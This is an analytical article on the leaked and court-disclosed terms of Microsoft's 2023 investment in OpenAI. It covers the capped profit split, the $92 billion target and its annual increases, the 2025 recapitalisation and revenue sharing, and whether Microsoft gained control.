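# The leaked terms of Microsoft's 2023 investment in OpenAI

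## What was reported in January 2023

In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, the San Francisco company that had released the chatbot ChatGPT less than two months before. Neither company published the terms, but over about two weeks journalists learned many of them from confidential documents and people familiar with the talks. Microsoft was to take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment, then 49% until it reached a fixed limit, after which its claim would pass to the charity that controlled OpenAI. The terms led to disputes over whether the limit would ever have reduced investors' returns in practice, and whether Microsoft had in effect bought control of OpenAI without buying ordinary shares.

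### OpenAI before the deal

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. *The inside story of ChatGPT*, a Fortune cover story (Kahn, 2023), traces the idea to a dinner that July. The guests, among them Elon Musk and Sam Altman (later OpenAI's chief executive), believed in the possibility of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google had just bought DeepMind, a London laboratory trying to build AGI, and the guests worried that Google would build it first and monopolise the technology. The founding donors pledged $1 billion to a rival that would publish its research. According to tax records, the OpenAI nonprofit received only a fraction of this. The cost of training large neural networks soon reached tens of millions of dollars, and Altman and others concluded that a charity could not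 raise what they needed.

In 2019 they therefore set up a business arm under the charity, a capped-profit company that could take money from investors but limited each investor's total return. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, quotes OpenAI's announcement that investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so $10 million could bring back up to $1 billion. OpenAI would negotiate the caps of later investors one by one, and it expected the multiples to fall as the company made progress. By 2021, according to Altman, they were in single digits. The 100-fold limit applied only to the earliest investors, though many people have taken it for a general rule.

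Any profit left after every investor had reached its cap (the residual) would go to the OpenAI nonprofit, whose board also kept control of the company and its intellectual property. Mathews and Kahn (2023) explain in *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say* that the arrangement was based on the premise that a company which built AGI would become the most valuable on the planet by some order of magnitude. In that case, even a very high cap would leave most of the money for the nonprofit.

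In July 2019 Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI and became its "preferred partner" for commercialising its technology. In 2021 Microsoft invested another $2 billion without disclosing the amount. Its third investment, in 2023, was $10 billion.

### The leak

Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* (2023) first reported the terms late on 9 January. It attributed the size of the investment, a $29 billion valuation of OpenAI, and the division of profits to people familiar with the matter. Microsoft would get 75% of profits until it recouped its investment. After that, Microsoft would have a "49% stake", other investors another 49%, and the nonprofit 2%. Semafor also described documents sent to prospective investors in the preceding weeks, but used them only for the timetable, which had the deal closing by the end of 2022. That date had passed, and Semafor could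 not establish whether the deal had closed. It warned that the terms and the amount could still change, or the deal could collapse. OpenAI would spend most of the money on Microsoft's own cloud service. Whether that spending counted towards paying Microsoft back would greatly affect the calculation, but this was unclear. Both companies declined to comment.

Fortune published an article by Mathews and Kahn the next morning. They had their own sources for an investment of up to $10 billion but relied on Semafor for the 75% and 49% figures, so their article did not independently confirm the profit split. Semafor had presented the $29 billion as OpenAI's value in a funding round that Microsoft and several venture firms would share. Fortune instead reported that the venture firms were making a separate tender offer to buy existing holdings from employees and other insiders, and that the $29 billion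 was the valuation in that offer. Neither transaction had final terms, and Fortune could not tell whether the $10 billion was all cash or included the value of Microsoft's services. Microsoft and OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, declined to comment.

By 11 January the two journalists had seen documents themselves. Fortune's *Inside the structure of OpenAI's looming new investment from Microsoft and VCs* drew on a table of the capital each party had contributed. According to the table, Microsoft had already invested $3 billion, of which only the $1 billion from 2019 was publicly known, and the new money would bring the total to $13 billion. The documents also set out the order in which investors would be repaid once OpenAI made a profit. "First close partners" would get their principal back first, and 75% of profits would then go to Microsoft until it had recovered its investment.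 Fortune could not identify the first close partners, who might have been OpenAI's early backers (Khosla Ventures and the foundation of the investor Reid Hoffman) or some later group.

The documents also put Microsoft's cap at $92 billion, which it could reach if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. In that case, the venture firms in the tender offer could make up to $150 billion. Microsoft's cap is about seven times its $13 billion investment, which fits Altman's remark about single digits. Fortune's wording on 11 January leaves unclear whether the $92 billion includes the return of the original $13 billion. Two weeks later Kahn (2023), in *Who's getting the better deal in Microsoft's $10 billion tie-up*, treated it as profit on top of the principal, for a total of $105 billion.

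OpenAI projected a loss of more than $508 million for 2022, on costs of about $544.5 million. Both of Kahn's later pieces give $544.5 million as the loss, which looks like a mistake. The cover story divides the projected spending into computing and data ($416.45 million), staff ($89.31 million) and other operations ($38.75 million), a total of $544.51 million before revenue is subtracted. Subtracting the roughly $35 million of revenue that Mathews and Kahn got from their sources gives a loss close to the $508 million that Fortune first reported. OpenAI forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023 and more than $1 billion for 2024, but the documents contained no forecast of its costs in those years and no date for a first profit. An OpenAI spokeswoman declined to comment on the 11 January report, and Microsoft did not respond.

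Fortune had reported the $92 billion cap as fixed. The Information, a subscription news site that covers the technology industry, reported a plan to let investors' maximum payouts grow by 20% a year, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft to invest ten billion US dollars in OpenAI* (2023), which relayed the story on 12 January. According to the forum post on the profit cap, which cites The Information and The Economist, the annual increase was to start in 2025, and OpenAI had never discussed or acknowledged it. The Decoder did not indicate what evidence The Information had, so many readers learned of the increase with less sourcing than Fortune gave for its figures. Two lawyers told Clark (2023), in *What OpenAI’s ‘Bonkers’ Deal Structure Means For Silicon Valley*, a column in The Information, that they had never seen a deal structure like it in venture investing.

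Microsoft confirmed on 23 January that it was investing in OpenAI but gave few details. *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI* (Bass, 2023), a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune, notes that the statement from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave no amount. The figure of $10 billion, spread over several years, came from an unnamed person. Two others said that much of the value would take the form of computing power on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, as it had in the earlier investment. One of Bass's sources also said that Microsoft would get nearly half of the returns until it reached a predetermined cap. That agrees with the 49% but leaves out the 75%. Perhaps the source was simplifying, since the lower share would apply for most of the life of the arrangement, but Microsoft's announcement did not settle the question.

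In the newsletter of 24 January, Kahn listed what outsiders still did not know, including how much of the $10 billion was cash, over how many years Microsoft would deliver it, and whether Microsoft owed OpenAI anything for using its technology in products such as the search engine Bing. The cover story appeared the next day with the fullest version of the split, and the companies again declined to comment on the figures. The central figure, $92 billion, was confirmed in May 2026 during the trial of Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft planning documents from early 2023, which came out in court, contained the same figure.

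### A share of profits and a stake

Semafor's phrase "49% stake" suggested that Microsoft would own almost half of OpenAI, and The Decoder used it in a subheading on 10 January. *How Microsoft's multibillion-dollar alliance with OpenAI really works* (Financial Times, 2023) observed that press reports continued to suggest this for months after the deal. The documents that Fortune saw instead described a right to 49% of profits. Fortune's own language was not always careful. Kahn's newsletter said that Microsoft's "shares" would revert to the nonprofit and that Microsoft would "essentially" own OpenAI for a long time, by which Kahn meant that its claim on the profits would take many years to pay off.

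As Fortune reported it, Microsoft's right to a share of OpenAI's profits would end once Microsoft had collected a fixed sum. After that, Microsoft would receive nothing more, however valuable OpenAI had become, and its share of later profits would go to the nonprofit. Until OpenAI made a profit, the right would pay nothing. By contrast, someone who holds 49% of a company's ordinary shares owns 49% of its value for as long as they keep the shares, can sell them at a gain, and can usually vote. If OpenAI came to be worth $1 trillion, such a holding would be worth $490 billion.

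Mathews and Kahn had remarked that Semafor gave Microsoft's stake after the payback but not before it. If 75% and 49% are both shares of profit, there was no earlier stake to report, and Microsoft's share of profit would drop from 75% to 49% after the payback.

Other investors had the same kind of claim. The Information's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* reported later in 2023 that in the tender offer they bought "profit units", or rights to future profits, from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $27 billion. The Financial Times found that none of OpenAI's backers held conventional equity. They had rights to one subsidiary's profits, up to a limit, and the charity was at the top of the corporate structure.

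In December 2023, after competition authorities in Britain and the United States had begun to look at the partnership, a Microsoft spokesperson said that the company "does not own any portion of OpenAI" and was entitled only to a share of profit distributions. The spokesperson kept the details confidential (Los Angeles Times, *Microsoft’s answer to OpenAI inquiry*, 2023). The confusion was not limited to the press. A chart on OpenAI's website had called Microsoft a "minority owner" until OpenAI changed the label to "minority economic interest" at about the same time. OpenAI told the Financial Times that the edit clarified Microsoft's position and reflected no change in the agreement.

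Microsoft had an obvious motive for this statement, because a company can more easily deny controlling another if it owns no part of it. But the description matches the documents that Fortune had seen eleven months earlier, when OpenAI was using them to raise money, so Microsoft is unlikely to have invented it for regulators. The description remained accurate until OpenAI's recapitalisation in October 2025. OpenAI then turned its business arm into a public benefit corporation that can issue ordinary shares, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. Microsoft received a stake that it put at roughly 27%, in a statement quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler.

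## How the profits were to be divided

OpenAI was to pay its investors in a fixed order, and their shares of the profit would change as total payouts grew. Fortune printed a chart of the order with its article of 11 January 2023. The table below combines the terms in that article with the 49%, 49% and 2% split that Semafor had reported two days earlier.

| Sum still to be paid | Microsoft | Employees and other investors | OpenAI nonprofit |
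|---|---|---|---|
| First close partners' principal | nothing | 100%, all to first close partners | nothing |
| Microsoft's principal of $13 billion | 75% | 25% | nothing |
| The rest of the caps | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| None (the residual) | nothing | nothing | 100% |

Fortune's text leaves out who would get the other 25% of profits while Microsoft recovered its principal. Breakdowns attributed to the chart give it to employees and the first close partners, and split the later 49% that would not go to Microsoft into 41% for employees and 8% for the first close partners. These smaller shares are less certain than Microsoft's 75% and 49% because the article itself does not contain them.

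An exhibit from Musk v. Altman suggests that the first close partners were OpenAI's early backers. According to The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI*, the exhibit lists Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's foundation at $50 million each, the University of Michigan at $20 million, a fund of the start-up investor Y Combinator at $10 million, and a trust of the former Google engineer Paul Buchheit at $3 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *University of Michigan’s $20M OpenAI Bet Is Now Worth $2 Billion* (2026) adds that Michigan was reportedly due to be paid before Microsoft, as the first close partners were in Fortune's documents. If these five were the whole group, their principal totaled $133 million, about 1% of what Microsoft had to recover.

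The order of payment set no date by which OpenAI had to pay anyone. Employees held their rights to profit through a separate company, Aestas. The notice at the front of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) warns them that the company might never make a profit, and that it could spend any or all of OpenAI's cash flow on research instead of paying them. The agreement does not cover Microsoft, but Microsoft's profits were to come from the same subsidiary, OpenAI Global, so cash that OpenAI reinvested would presumably not have reached Microsoft either.

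Employees also had to stay to earn their share of the profits. Under the standard terms, a quarter of an employee's units vested after one year and the rest vested monthly over the next three. If someone left early, the profits on their unvested units went to the remaining members of Aestas, so the nonprofit would have gained nothing from departures.

### A worked example

If OpenAI pays out all its profit, Microsoft gets 75 cents of each dollar until it has received $13 billion. That takes about $17.3 billion of profit ($13 billion ÷ 0.75), not counting the small sum due to the first-close partners.

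Microsoft then gets 49 cents of each dollar of profit until it reaches its $92 billion cap. If the cap includes the $13 billion of principal, Microsoft has $79 billion left to collect, which takes another $161.2 billion of profit. Kahn instead counted the $92 billion as a gain on top of the principal, which leaves the full $92 billion to collect and takes another $187.8 billion of profit. The table gives both results in billions of dollars, rounded.

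| | Cap includes principal | Cap is on top of principal |
|---|---|---|
| Total profit when Microsoft reaches its cap | 178.6 | 205.1 |
| Paid to Microsoft | 92 | 105 |
| Paid to employees and other investors | 83.3 | 96.3 |
| Paid to the nonprofit | 3.2 | 3.8 |

To estimate how long this might take, Kahn supposed that OpenAI would make a profit of $350 million in 2024 and double it every year, while calling these assumptions hugely optimistic. Under those assumptions, Microsoft would recover its principal during 2029. It would reach a total of $92 billion at the very end of 2032, or $105 billion during 2033.

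### The memo to Microsoft's board

The trial produced better evidence of what the $92 billion was. On 11 May 2026 Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, questioned Satya Nadella about a memo that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent to the board in January 2023. According to GeekWire, a technology news site that followed the hearing by audio, Smith projected a $92 billion return on Microsoft's total investment of $13 billion, and Nadella confirmed the figures.

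Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, gives the agreement's term for this sum, "target redemption amount," and describes it as the expected overall return. The sum was the upper limit of Microsoft's claim, so "expected" is too strong. Nadella made a similar point on the stand when he told Molo to write "zero" or "negative" beside the 92, because Microsoft could have lost its money.

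An unsigned online compilation of findings from the court file, *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, divides the sum by investment:

| Investment | Target redemption amount | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, 2019 | $20 billion | 20 |
| $2 billion, 2021 | $12 billion | 6 |
| $10 billion, 2023 | $60 billion | 6 |

The three targets add up to exactly $92 billion. They also support Altman's remark that the multiples had fallen to single digits by 2021. Microsoft invested another $750 million in late 2024, but the compilation gives no separate target for that investment.

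The $92 billion probably included the principal. In the exhibit on early investors, Michigan's $20 million had a target of $2 billion, 100 times the investment. That matches the limit OpenAI had announced for its first round, which applied to everything an investor could receive. Michigan's target therefore appears to include its original $20 million. If the agreement defined Microsoft's target in the same way, Microsoft's claim would have ended at $92 billion, after about $179 billion of profit, and Kahn's $105 billion counted the principal twice. The contract's wording could still prove this wrong, but nothing disclosed at the trial supports the higher total.

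Under the old terms, Michigan could have received at most $2 billion, whatever OpenAI was worth. The Next Web mistook this limit for the present value of Michigan's stake.

### The annual increase

According to GeekWire, Smith's memo also had a footnote about a 20% annual increase in the return starting in 2025. This supports The Information's January 2023 report.

The increase compounds, so an unpaid cap of $92 billion grows to $92 billion × 1.2ⁿ after *n* years and doubles in 3.8 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.2). Molo told the court that the sum would more than double in less than four years, which is correct if the increase applied to all of it. In the compilation, however, the 20% applies only to the $60 billion target from 2023. In that case the other $32 billion would have stayed fixed, and Microsoft's total would have taken 5.1 years to double.

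| Annual increases | All $92 billion grows | Only the $60 billion grows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $110 billion | $104 billion |
| 2 | $132 billion | $118 billion |
| 4 | $191 billion | $156 billion |
| 6 | $275 billion | $211 billion |
| 10 | $570 billion | $404 billion |

It is hard to choose between the two. The compilation has no named author, but it cites the judge's ruling of January 2026 and a pretrial filing for its figures. Molo was cross-examining a hostile witness and had a strong incentive to use the larger number. But both court reports connect the footnote with the whole $92 billion, and neither mentions an exception for the earlier investments.

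Luciano-Adams also reports an adjustment for inflation on top of the 20%, which GeekWire does not mention. The court reports do not specify which measure of inflation the agreement used or whether the adjustment began before 2025. Its effect would have been modest compared with the 20%. Inflation of 3% a year would shorten the doubling time from 3.8 years to about 3.3.

A larger uncertainty is whether the 20% applied to the original target or only to the part OpenAI had not yet paid. Luciano-Adams writes that the increases would continue until Microsoft met the target, which is consistent with either reading. Suppose Microsoft had received $42 billion of a $92 billion target. A 20% increase on the unpaid $50 billion would add $10 billion, while a 20% increase on the original target would add $18.4 billion.

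Before any payments, both methods give the same first increase of $18.4 billion. Microsoft would have had to receive at least that much within the year to keep the outstanding sum from growing. OpenAI would have needed an annual profit of at least $24.5 billion if Microsoft's share was 75%, or $37.6 billion if it was 49%.

If profits doubled along Kahn's path, the whole $92 billion grew every January from 2025, and Microsoft's later share stayed at 49%, Microsoft would wait until 2035 instead of 2032 to be paid in full. This date would be the same whether the increase applied to the unpaid part or to the full target, but the totals would differ greatly. Microsoft would collect about $497 billion if the increase applied to the unpaid part, and about $684 billion if it applied to the full target.

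### The caps of all the parties

Microsoft's cap was one of several that OpenAI had to pay before the residual began. According to Luciano-Adams, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk on 7 May 2026, put the total at $275 billion before any annual increases, including $92 billion for Microsoft and $6.08 billion for the nonprofit. The compilation cites the judge's ruling for an overall cap "north of $250 billion", which is consistent with Schizer's total, although it connects the figure with the company as OpenAI set it up in 2019.

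The nonprofit therefore had two claims on the profits. Besides the residual, it had a capped claim like an investor's, in return for intellectual property that the agreement valued at $60.8 million. The target of $6.08 billion is 100 times that value, the same multiple as Michigan's. That target is 2.2% of the $275 billion, so the 2% that Semafor reported was probably the rate at which OpenAI would pay off this claim. Schizer questioned whether such a small share was fair to the nonprofit.

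Fortune gave $150 billion as the venture firms' limit, but the compilation lists that amount as the target for an interest in OpenAI Global that Aestas received on 23 January 2023, the day Microsoft announced its investment. Since the venture firms were buying their rights from employees, Fortune's figure was probably the limit for everyone whose rights came through Aestas, including the staff who did not sell. The firms would have had a claim to only part of it.

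Together, Microsoft, Aestas and the nonprofit account for $248.1 billion of Schizer's total, which leaves $26.9 billion. The five early investors would account for $13.3 billion of this if they all had the same multiple as Michigan, 100. The rest may have belonged to investors who joined between the first round and 2023, but the trial coverage does not identify them.

These totals give some support to the uncertain 41% and 8%. Everyone except Microsoft and the nonprofit had caps totaling $176.9 billion, and the $150 billion for Aestas is 85% of that. If employees got 41 of this group's 49 percentage points, their share was 84%. The match could be a coincidence, because the agreement did not set every share in proportion to a cap. Microsoft's cap was a third of the total for all parties, but it took 49% of the profits.

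Schizer's total also conflicts with Kahn's account, in which Microsoft's interest would revert to the nonprofit as soon as it reached its cap. In the worked example, Microsoft reaches its cap after $179 billion of profit, when employees and other investors have received only $83 billion of their $177 billion. If the nonprofit had taken over Microsoft's 49% immediately, it would have collected about $97 billion before the others reached their caps, and OpenAI would have needed about $370 billion of profit to pay every cap.

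That is incompatible with the nonprofit getting $6.08 billion of a $275 billion total. On Schizer's figures, employees and other investors would have received nearly all of the next $96 billion after Microsoft stopped receiving a share, and only then would the nonprofit have begun to receive the residual.

Each annual increase would have delayed the residual further. If the 20% increase applied only to Microsoft's 2023 investment, the amount to be paid before the residual began would have grown from $275 billion to $339 billion after four increases, assuming no payments in the meantime. Schizer, however, spoke of increases for investors in general. If every cap grew by 20% a year, including the nonprofit's own, that amount would have reached $570 billion after four increases.

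## Whether the cap limited investors' returns

OpenAI replaced investors' capped profit rights with ordinary shares in October 2025, before it had any profit to divide. No investor had reached a cap, so the dispute is about how much the caps would have limited returns if they had stayed in force. Defenders of the caps argue that investors accepted far less than ordinary shares could have earned and left the rest to a charity. Critics reply that the caps were too high and rising too fast to matter, and that Microsoft made its money from OpenAI in other ways.

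### The case that it did

OpenAI originally meant to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", Kahn (2019) recalled in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* when Microsoft made its first investment. According to OpenAI, its leaders realised in early 2017 that the computing power for AGI would cost billions of dollars. That July, co-founder Ilya Sutskever guessed that the hardware would cost less than $10 billion, but Microsoft alone has since invested more than that.

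The cap was a compromise between the charity's aim and its need for capital. Investors could earn enough to justify the risk, and the nonprofit would receive the rest. The return they needed depended on the chance of failure. Later investors took less risk, and OpenAI offered them lower caps. Suppose an investor expects to receive either the full cap or nothing. With a cap of 100 times the investment, as in OpenAI's first round, the investor breaks even if the chance of success is 1%. The break-even chance was 5% for Microsoft's $1 billion from 2019, which had a cap of 20 times, and 14% for its $13 billion as a whole, which had a cap of about seven times.

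Nadella testified that the return could as easily have been zero. That is a fair point, since OpenAI was losing half a billion dollars a year when Microsoft agreed to the $92 billion cap. He also described sacrifices beyond the $13 billion. According to GeekWire, he said Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams.

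John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified for OpenAI, argued that the nonprofit was better off for letting investors in. A courtroom post, *John Coates, OpenAI's expert witness, is running a demolition derby*, reports that he accepted that the nonprofit would own more of the business without outside investment, but preferred 30% of $200 billion to "a much larger share of a much smaller pie". This is a good reason to have investors, but it does not show that their caps were low enough.

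The value of the shares that replaced the caps is better evidence. The business news site Quartz gives an estimate of about $135 billion for Microsoft's 27% stake. Quartz pairs this with a valuation of more than $850 billion for OpenAI, but $135 billion is 27% of the earlier $500 billion valuation, which appears in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. At the time of the exchange, Microsoft's cap was $92 billion, or at most about $110 billion if the first annual increase had already taken effect. By May 2026 the nonprofit's slightly smaller stake was worth nearly $200 billion, according to Luciano-Adams, so Microsoft's was probably worth a little more. A fixed cap of $92 billion would have cost Microsoft more than half of its stake's value.

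### The case that it did not

On 14 July 2019, about a week before the companies announced the first investment, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote to Nadella and other executives that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies. She was not sure that it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit. Hood added that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from selling it cloud computing than from any capped return.

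Hood was writing privately to colleagues and had no reason to play down a limit on Microsoft's profits. Hood was presumably comparing the cap with the market value of public companies, which is plausible for a cap of $20 billion, Microsoft's target for the 2019 investment. But that cap was 20 times the investment, and Microsoft later accepted a cap of six times. OpenAI has also become far more valuable than almost any public company was in 2019, so a sum that looked unreachable then would now limit Microsoft's returns.

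The talks over Microsoft's second investment ended with a cap of six times the investment, down from 20. During those talks, in February 2021, Altman told Microsoft's team in another email from the same collection that the aim was "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The email suggests that OpenAI was not trying hard to hold Microsoft's returns down, but given the lower cap, its friendly tone is weak evidence of the terms.

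The annual increase is a more serious objection than the size of the cap. A fixed cap becomes stricter the longer investors wait for their money. If OpenAI had paid the $60 billion target on Microsoft's 2023 investment in one sum after ten years, Microsoft would have earned about 20% a year on its $10 billion. If the payment had come after 20 years, the return would have been about 9% a year.

With increases of 20% from 2025, the ten-year payment would instead have been $258 billion, a return of about 38% a year. The unpaid cap would have kept growing faster than most investments, however long OpenAI took to pay. This also weakens the comparison between Microsoft's cap and its shares, because a claim that grows by 20% a year can be worth more than its current amount if OpenAI can eventually pay it.

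David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, objected to how little of the capped money would go to the nonprofit. Its capped claim was 2.2% of the $275 billion total, and Microsoft's was about 15 times as large. Luciano-Adams reports that Schizer asked whether Microsoft's contribution had really been 15 times as important. If it was, he suggested, perhaps the parties should have done without the nonprofit.

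Going by the values in the agreement, the nonprofit got the better terms. Microsoft put in $13 billion, about 214 times the $60.8 million at which the agreement valued the nonprofit's intellectual property. The nonprofit's cap was 100 times its contribution, while Microsoft's was seven times. Schizer's complaint therefore holds only if $60.8 million was much too low. In dollars, Microsoft's cap was about 15 times the nonprofit's, which would match their contributions if the intellectual property had been worth about $860 million.

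That is possible, since the technology and the staff that came with it were the start of a company that investors valued at $29 billion in 2023. But much of that value came from work that investors paid for after 2019. Coates told the jury that some of Schizer's opinions had no quantitative analysis behind them, according to Local News Matters, a San Francisco Bay Area news site. The trial coverage includes no rival valuation of the intellectual property from Schizer, and the argument from proportion is weak without one.

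The 2.2% also leaves out the residual, which was supposed to be the nonprofit's main reward. Schizer's other argument, that the annual increases came at the residual's expense, is stronger. If the 20% applied to every unpaid cap, the first increase on $275 billion would have added $55 billion. OpenAI would have had to pay out more than that within the year to reduce the amount owed before the nonprofit could receive the residual.

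OpenAI was far from making such profits. Windows Central estimated that it lost about $11.5 billion between July and September 2025, the last full quarter before the recapitalisation. The publication based its estimate on the $3.1 billion that Microsoft deducted from its own income for its share of the losses. It appears to have used a 27% share, which Microsoft received only after the quarter ended, so the true loss could be somewhat different. Even so, OpenAI would have needed to go from losing more than $40 billion a year to distributing more than $55 billion.

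If the increase covered only Microsoft's 2023 investment, as the unsigned compilation of court findings indicates, the first year would have added $12 billion. OpenAI could not have paid that out of profits either, but a company of its size might have been able to within a few years. How far the caps favoured investors therefore depends heavily on a clause neither company has published.

### What Microsoft received instead of profits

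Microsoft received nothing from the profit split while OpenAI made losses, but OpenAI also owed Microsoft a 20% share of its revenue. These payments counted as a cost, so they reduced the profit left for everyone in the split, including the nonprofit. None of the disclosed terms count them towards Microsoft's cap.

According to documents leaked in November 2025, OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft were $493.8 million for 2024, which at 20% implies sales of about $2.5 billion. According to Sacra's *OpenAI 20% Revenue Share to Microsoft*, OpenAI projected that its revenue-share payments would total more than $13 billion for 2026 and 2027 combined, most of it to Microsoft.

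Microsoft also earned money by selling OpenAI computing power, as Hood had predicted. Ed Zitron, in *Microsoft Disclosures Suggest OpenAI Sales Account For Around 70% Of FY26 AI*, quotes Microsoft's figure of $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI for the year to June 2026. This was about 7% of Microsoft's total revenue and nearly twice what it had invested in OpenAI since 2019. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported that Microsoft took in another $10 billion from OpenAI in the following quarter, about 11% of its revenue for that quarter.

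The $24.1 billion combines the revenue share with cloud sales, and Microsoft gives no breakdown. If Sacra's projection is roughly right, the revenue share comes to between $6 billion and $7 billion a year, so cloud sales probably made up most of the total. Cloud sales require data centres, chips and electricity, whereas the revenue share costs Microsoft almost nothing to collect. At the end of June, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6 billion of the total.

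The same caution applies to estimates of what Microsoft has earned over the whole partnership. Quartz reports that jurors heard recorded testimony from Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, putting total revenue at about $9.5 billion. The day after Nadella testified, The Information reported that Microsoft had already made back double its $13 billion, or about $26 billion. The difference may be largely due to timing, because Wetter gave his deposition well before the trial and OpenAI's payments were rising fast. Both figures are revenue before subtracting what Microsoft spent to earn it.

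These sums support Hood's prediction about where the money would come from. They also qualify Nadella's claim that Microsoft could have ended up with nothing. Microsoft could have lost its investment, but OpenAI was spending much of it on Microsoft's cloud service, so some of the money was coming back as revenue from the start.

### The recapitalisation and the 2026 amendment

In September 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would receive at least $100 billion of equity in the new public benefit corporation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025) described the preceding negotiations with Microsoft as painful. In the final terms, the following month, Microsoft had about 27% of the shares and the nonprofit had 26%, worth $130 billion at a valuation of $500 billion.

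The exchange removed the caps, which also ended the nonprofit's claim to the residual. Nadella suggested at the trial that Microsoft could have expected a larger stake if OpenAI had become an ordinary company instead of a public benefit corporation.

The revenue share survived the recapitalisation. According to Sacra, the companies extended it from 2030 to 2032, and OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Azure services. In 2026 they changed the terms again and limited the total revenue share. GeekWire, citing a report in The Information, puts the limit at $38 billion. At a 20% share, OpenAI would reach that limit after $190 billion of sales.

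The Information put OpenAI's saving from the amendment at $97 billion. If this is the difference between the payments OpenAI had expected to make and the new limit, it had expected to pay Microsoft about $135 billion in revenue share, more than the original cap on Microsoft's profits. For most of the partnership, OpenAI had therefore capped only Microsoft's claim on profits, which was smaller and less certain than its claim on revenue.

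### Whether the nonprofit gained

Nadella told the court that the partnership had created "one of the largest nonprofits in the world", which is correct if measured by the value of its shares. Before the recapitalisation, the nonprofit had a claim on distant profits and little to spend. On cross-examination, Nadella could not name any full-time employees it had before March 2026, or any grants it had made. The nonprofit can now sell its shares or borrow against them, if the terms of its holding allow.

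The nonprofit has 26% of the shares. Under the old terms, it would have received 2% of profits until OpenAI had paid all the caps, and 100% after that. Which arrangement is better for the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out.

Suppose OpenAI pays out all its profits at once, and the nonprofit keeps its full 26%. With caps of $275 billion, the old terms would have given the nonprofit $6.08 billion plus everything above $275 billion, which is more than 26% of the total once the payout passes $363 billion. Each annual increase in the caps before the payout raises this break-even point, shown here in billions of dollars.

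| Annual increases before payout | All caps grow | Only Microsoft's 2023 target grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 363 | 363 |
| 4 | 754 | 450 |
| 10 | 2,250 | 784 |

OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion in May 2026 was above most of these figures. In a sale of the whole company at that price, after two annual increases, the old terms would have given the nonprofit about $465 billion if all the caps had grown, or $557 billion if only Microsoft's 2023 target had. The nonprofit's shares were worth less than $200 billion, so on this measure it gave up more than half of what the old terms would have given it.

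There are good reasons to doubt that measure. The $275 billion comes from the 2023 agreement and leaves out later investors, whose capped returns would also have been paid before the residual. No one was offering to buy OpenAI outright, and while the nonprofit waited for profits, the caps might have grown larger than the company's value. If OpenAI's value grew by 10% a year from $852 billion and every cap grew by 20% a year, with no payouts, the 26% would be worth more than the residual after about six years. After nine years, the caps would exceed the company's entire value.

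The valuation also depends on the recapitalisation. Bret Taylor, the nonprofit's chairman, testified that the new structure "can attract a broad range of investment", according to Luciano-Adams. The investors who valued OpenAI at $852 billion were buying uncapped shares, and some might not have invested on the old terms. Coates's argument about the pie is more persuasive here than for 2023, when OpenAI raised $10 billion under a cap. However, no one can know how much OpenAI would have raised if the caps had stayed.

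The nonprofit probably gained if OpenAI takes many years to make large profits, or never makes them. It lost if AGI makes OpenAI worth more than any company before it, which is the case the founders had in mind in 2019. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion after ten annual increases in every cap, the nonprofit would get $2.6 trillion from its 26%, compared with about $8.3 trillion under the old terms.

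The size of the nonprofit's stake also suggests that the other parties thought the caps might limit their returns. If everyone had expected OpenAI's profits to stay below the caps, the nonprofit's claim to profits above them would have been worthless, and its capped claim would have justified only about 2% of the shares. It received 26%. The other parties may have given up some of the difference to secure the nonprofit's consent, or the approval of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who reviewed the restructuring. But at a valuation of $500 billion, the extra 24% was worth about $120 billion, which is a lot to give up for consent and approval alone.

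## Whether the deal gave Microsoft control of OpenAI

The terms that journalists published in January 2023 covered who would receive OpenAI's profits. They did not cover who could appoint its directors, approve its deals or decide what it built. An investor can receive three quarters of a company's profits without having any say in how it is run, and a supplier can sometimes dictate terms to a company without any claim on its profits. Whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI therefore depends on other contracts, parts of which became public later through a British competition inquiry and Musk's lawsuit.

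### Formal powers

The fullest public account of those contracts is *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. Under the 2023 agreements, a company wholly owned by the OpenAI nonprofit managed the business, including its strategy and daily operations. Microsoft could not appoint a director at any level, and OpenAI alone decided which models to develop.

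In a deposition quoted by GeekWire, Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" and "no role, to be super clear." This is right about the nonprofit's board, but investors in the business arm could vote on a narrow set of matters that affected their money. The CMA also found that the 2019 and 2021 agreements let Microsoft appoint a director of the nonprofit, which it never did. The 2023 agreements contained no such right.

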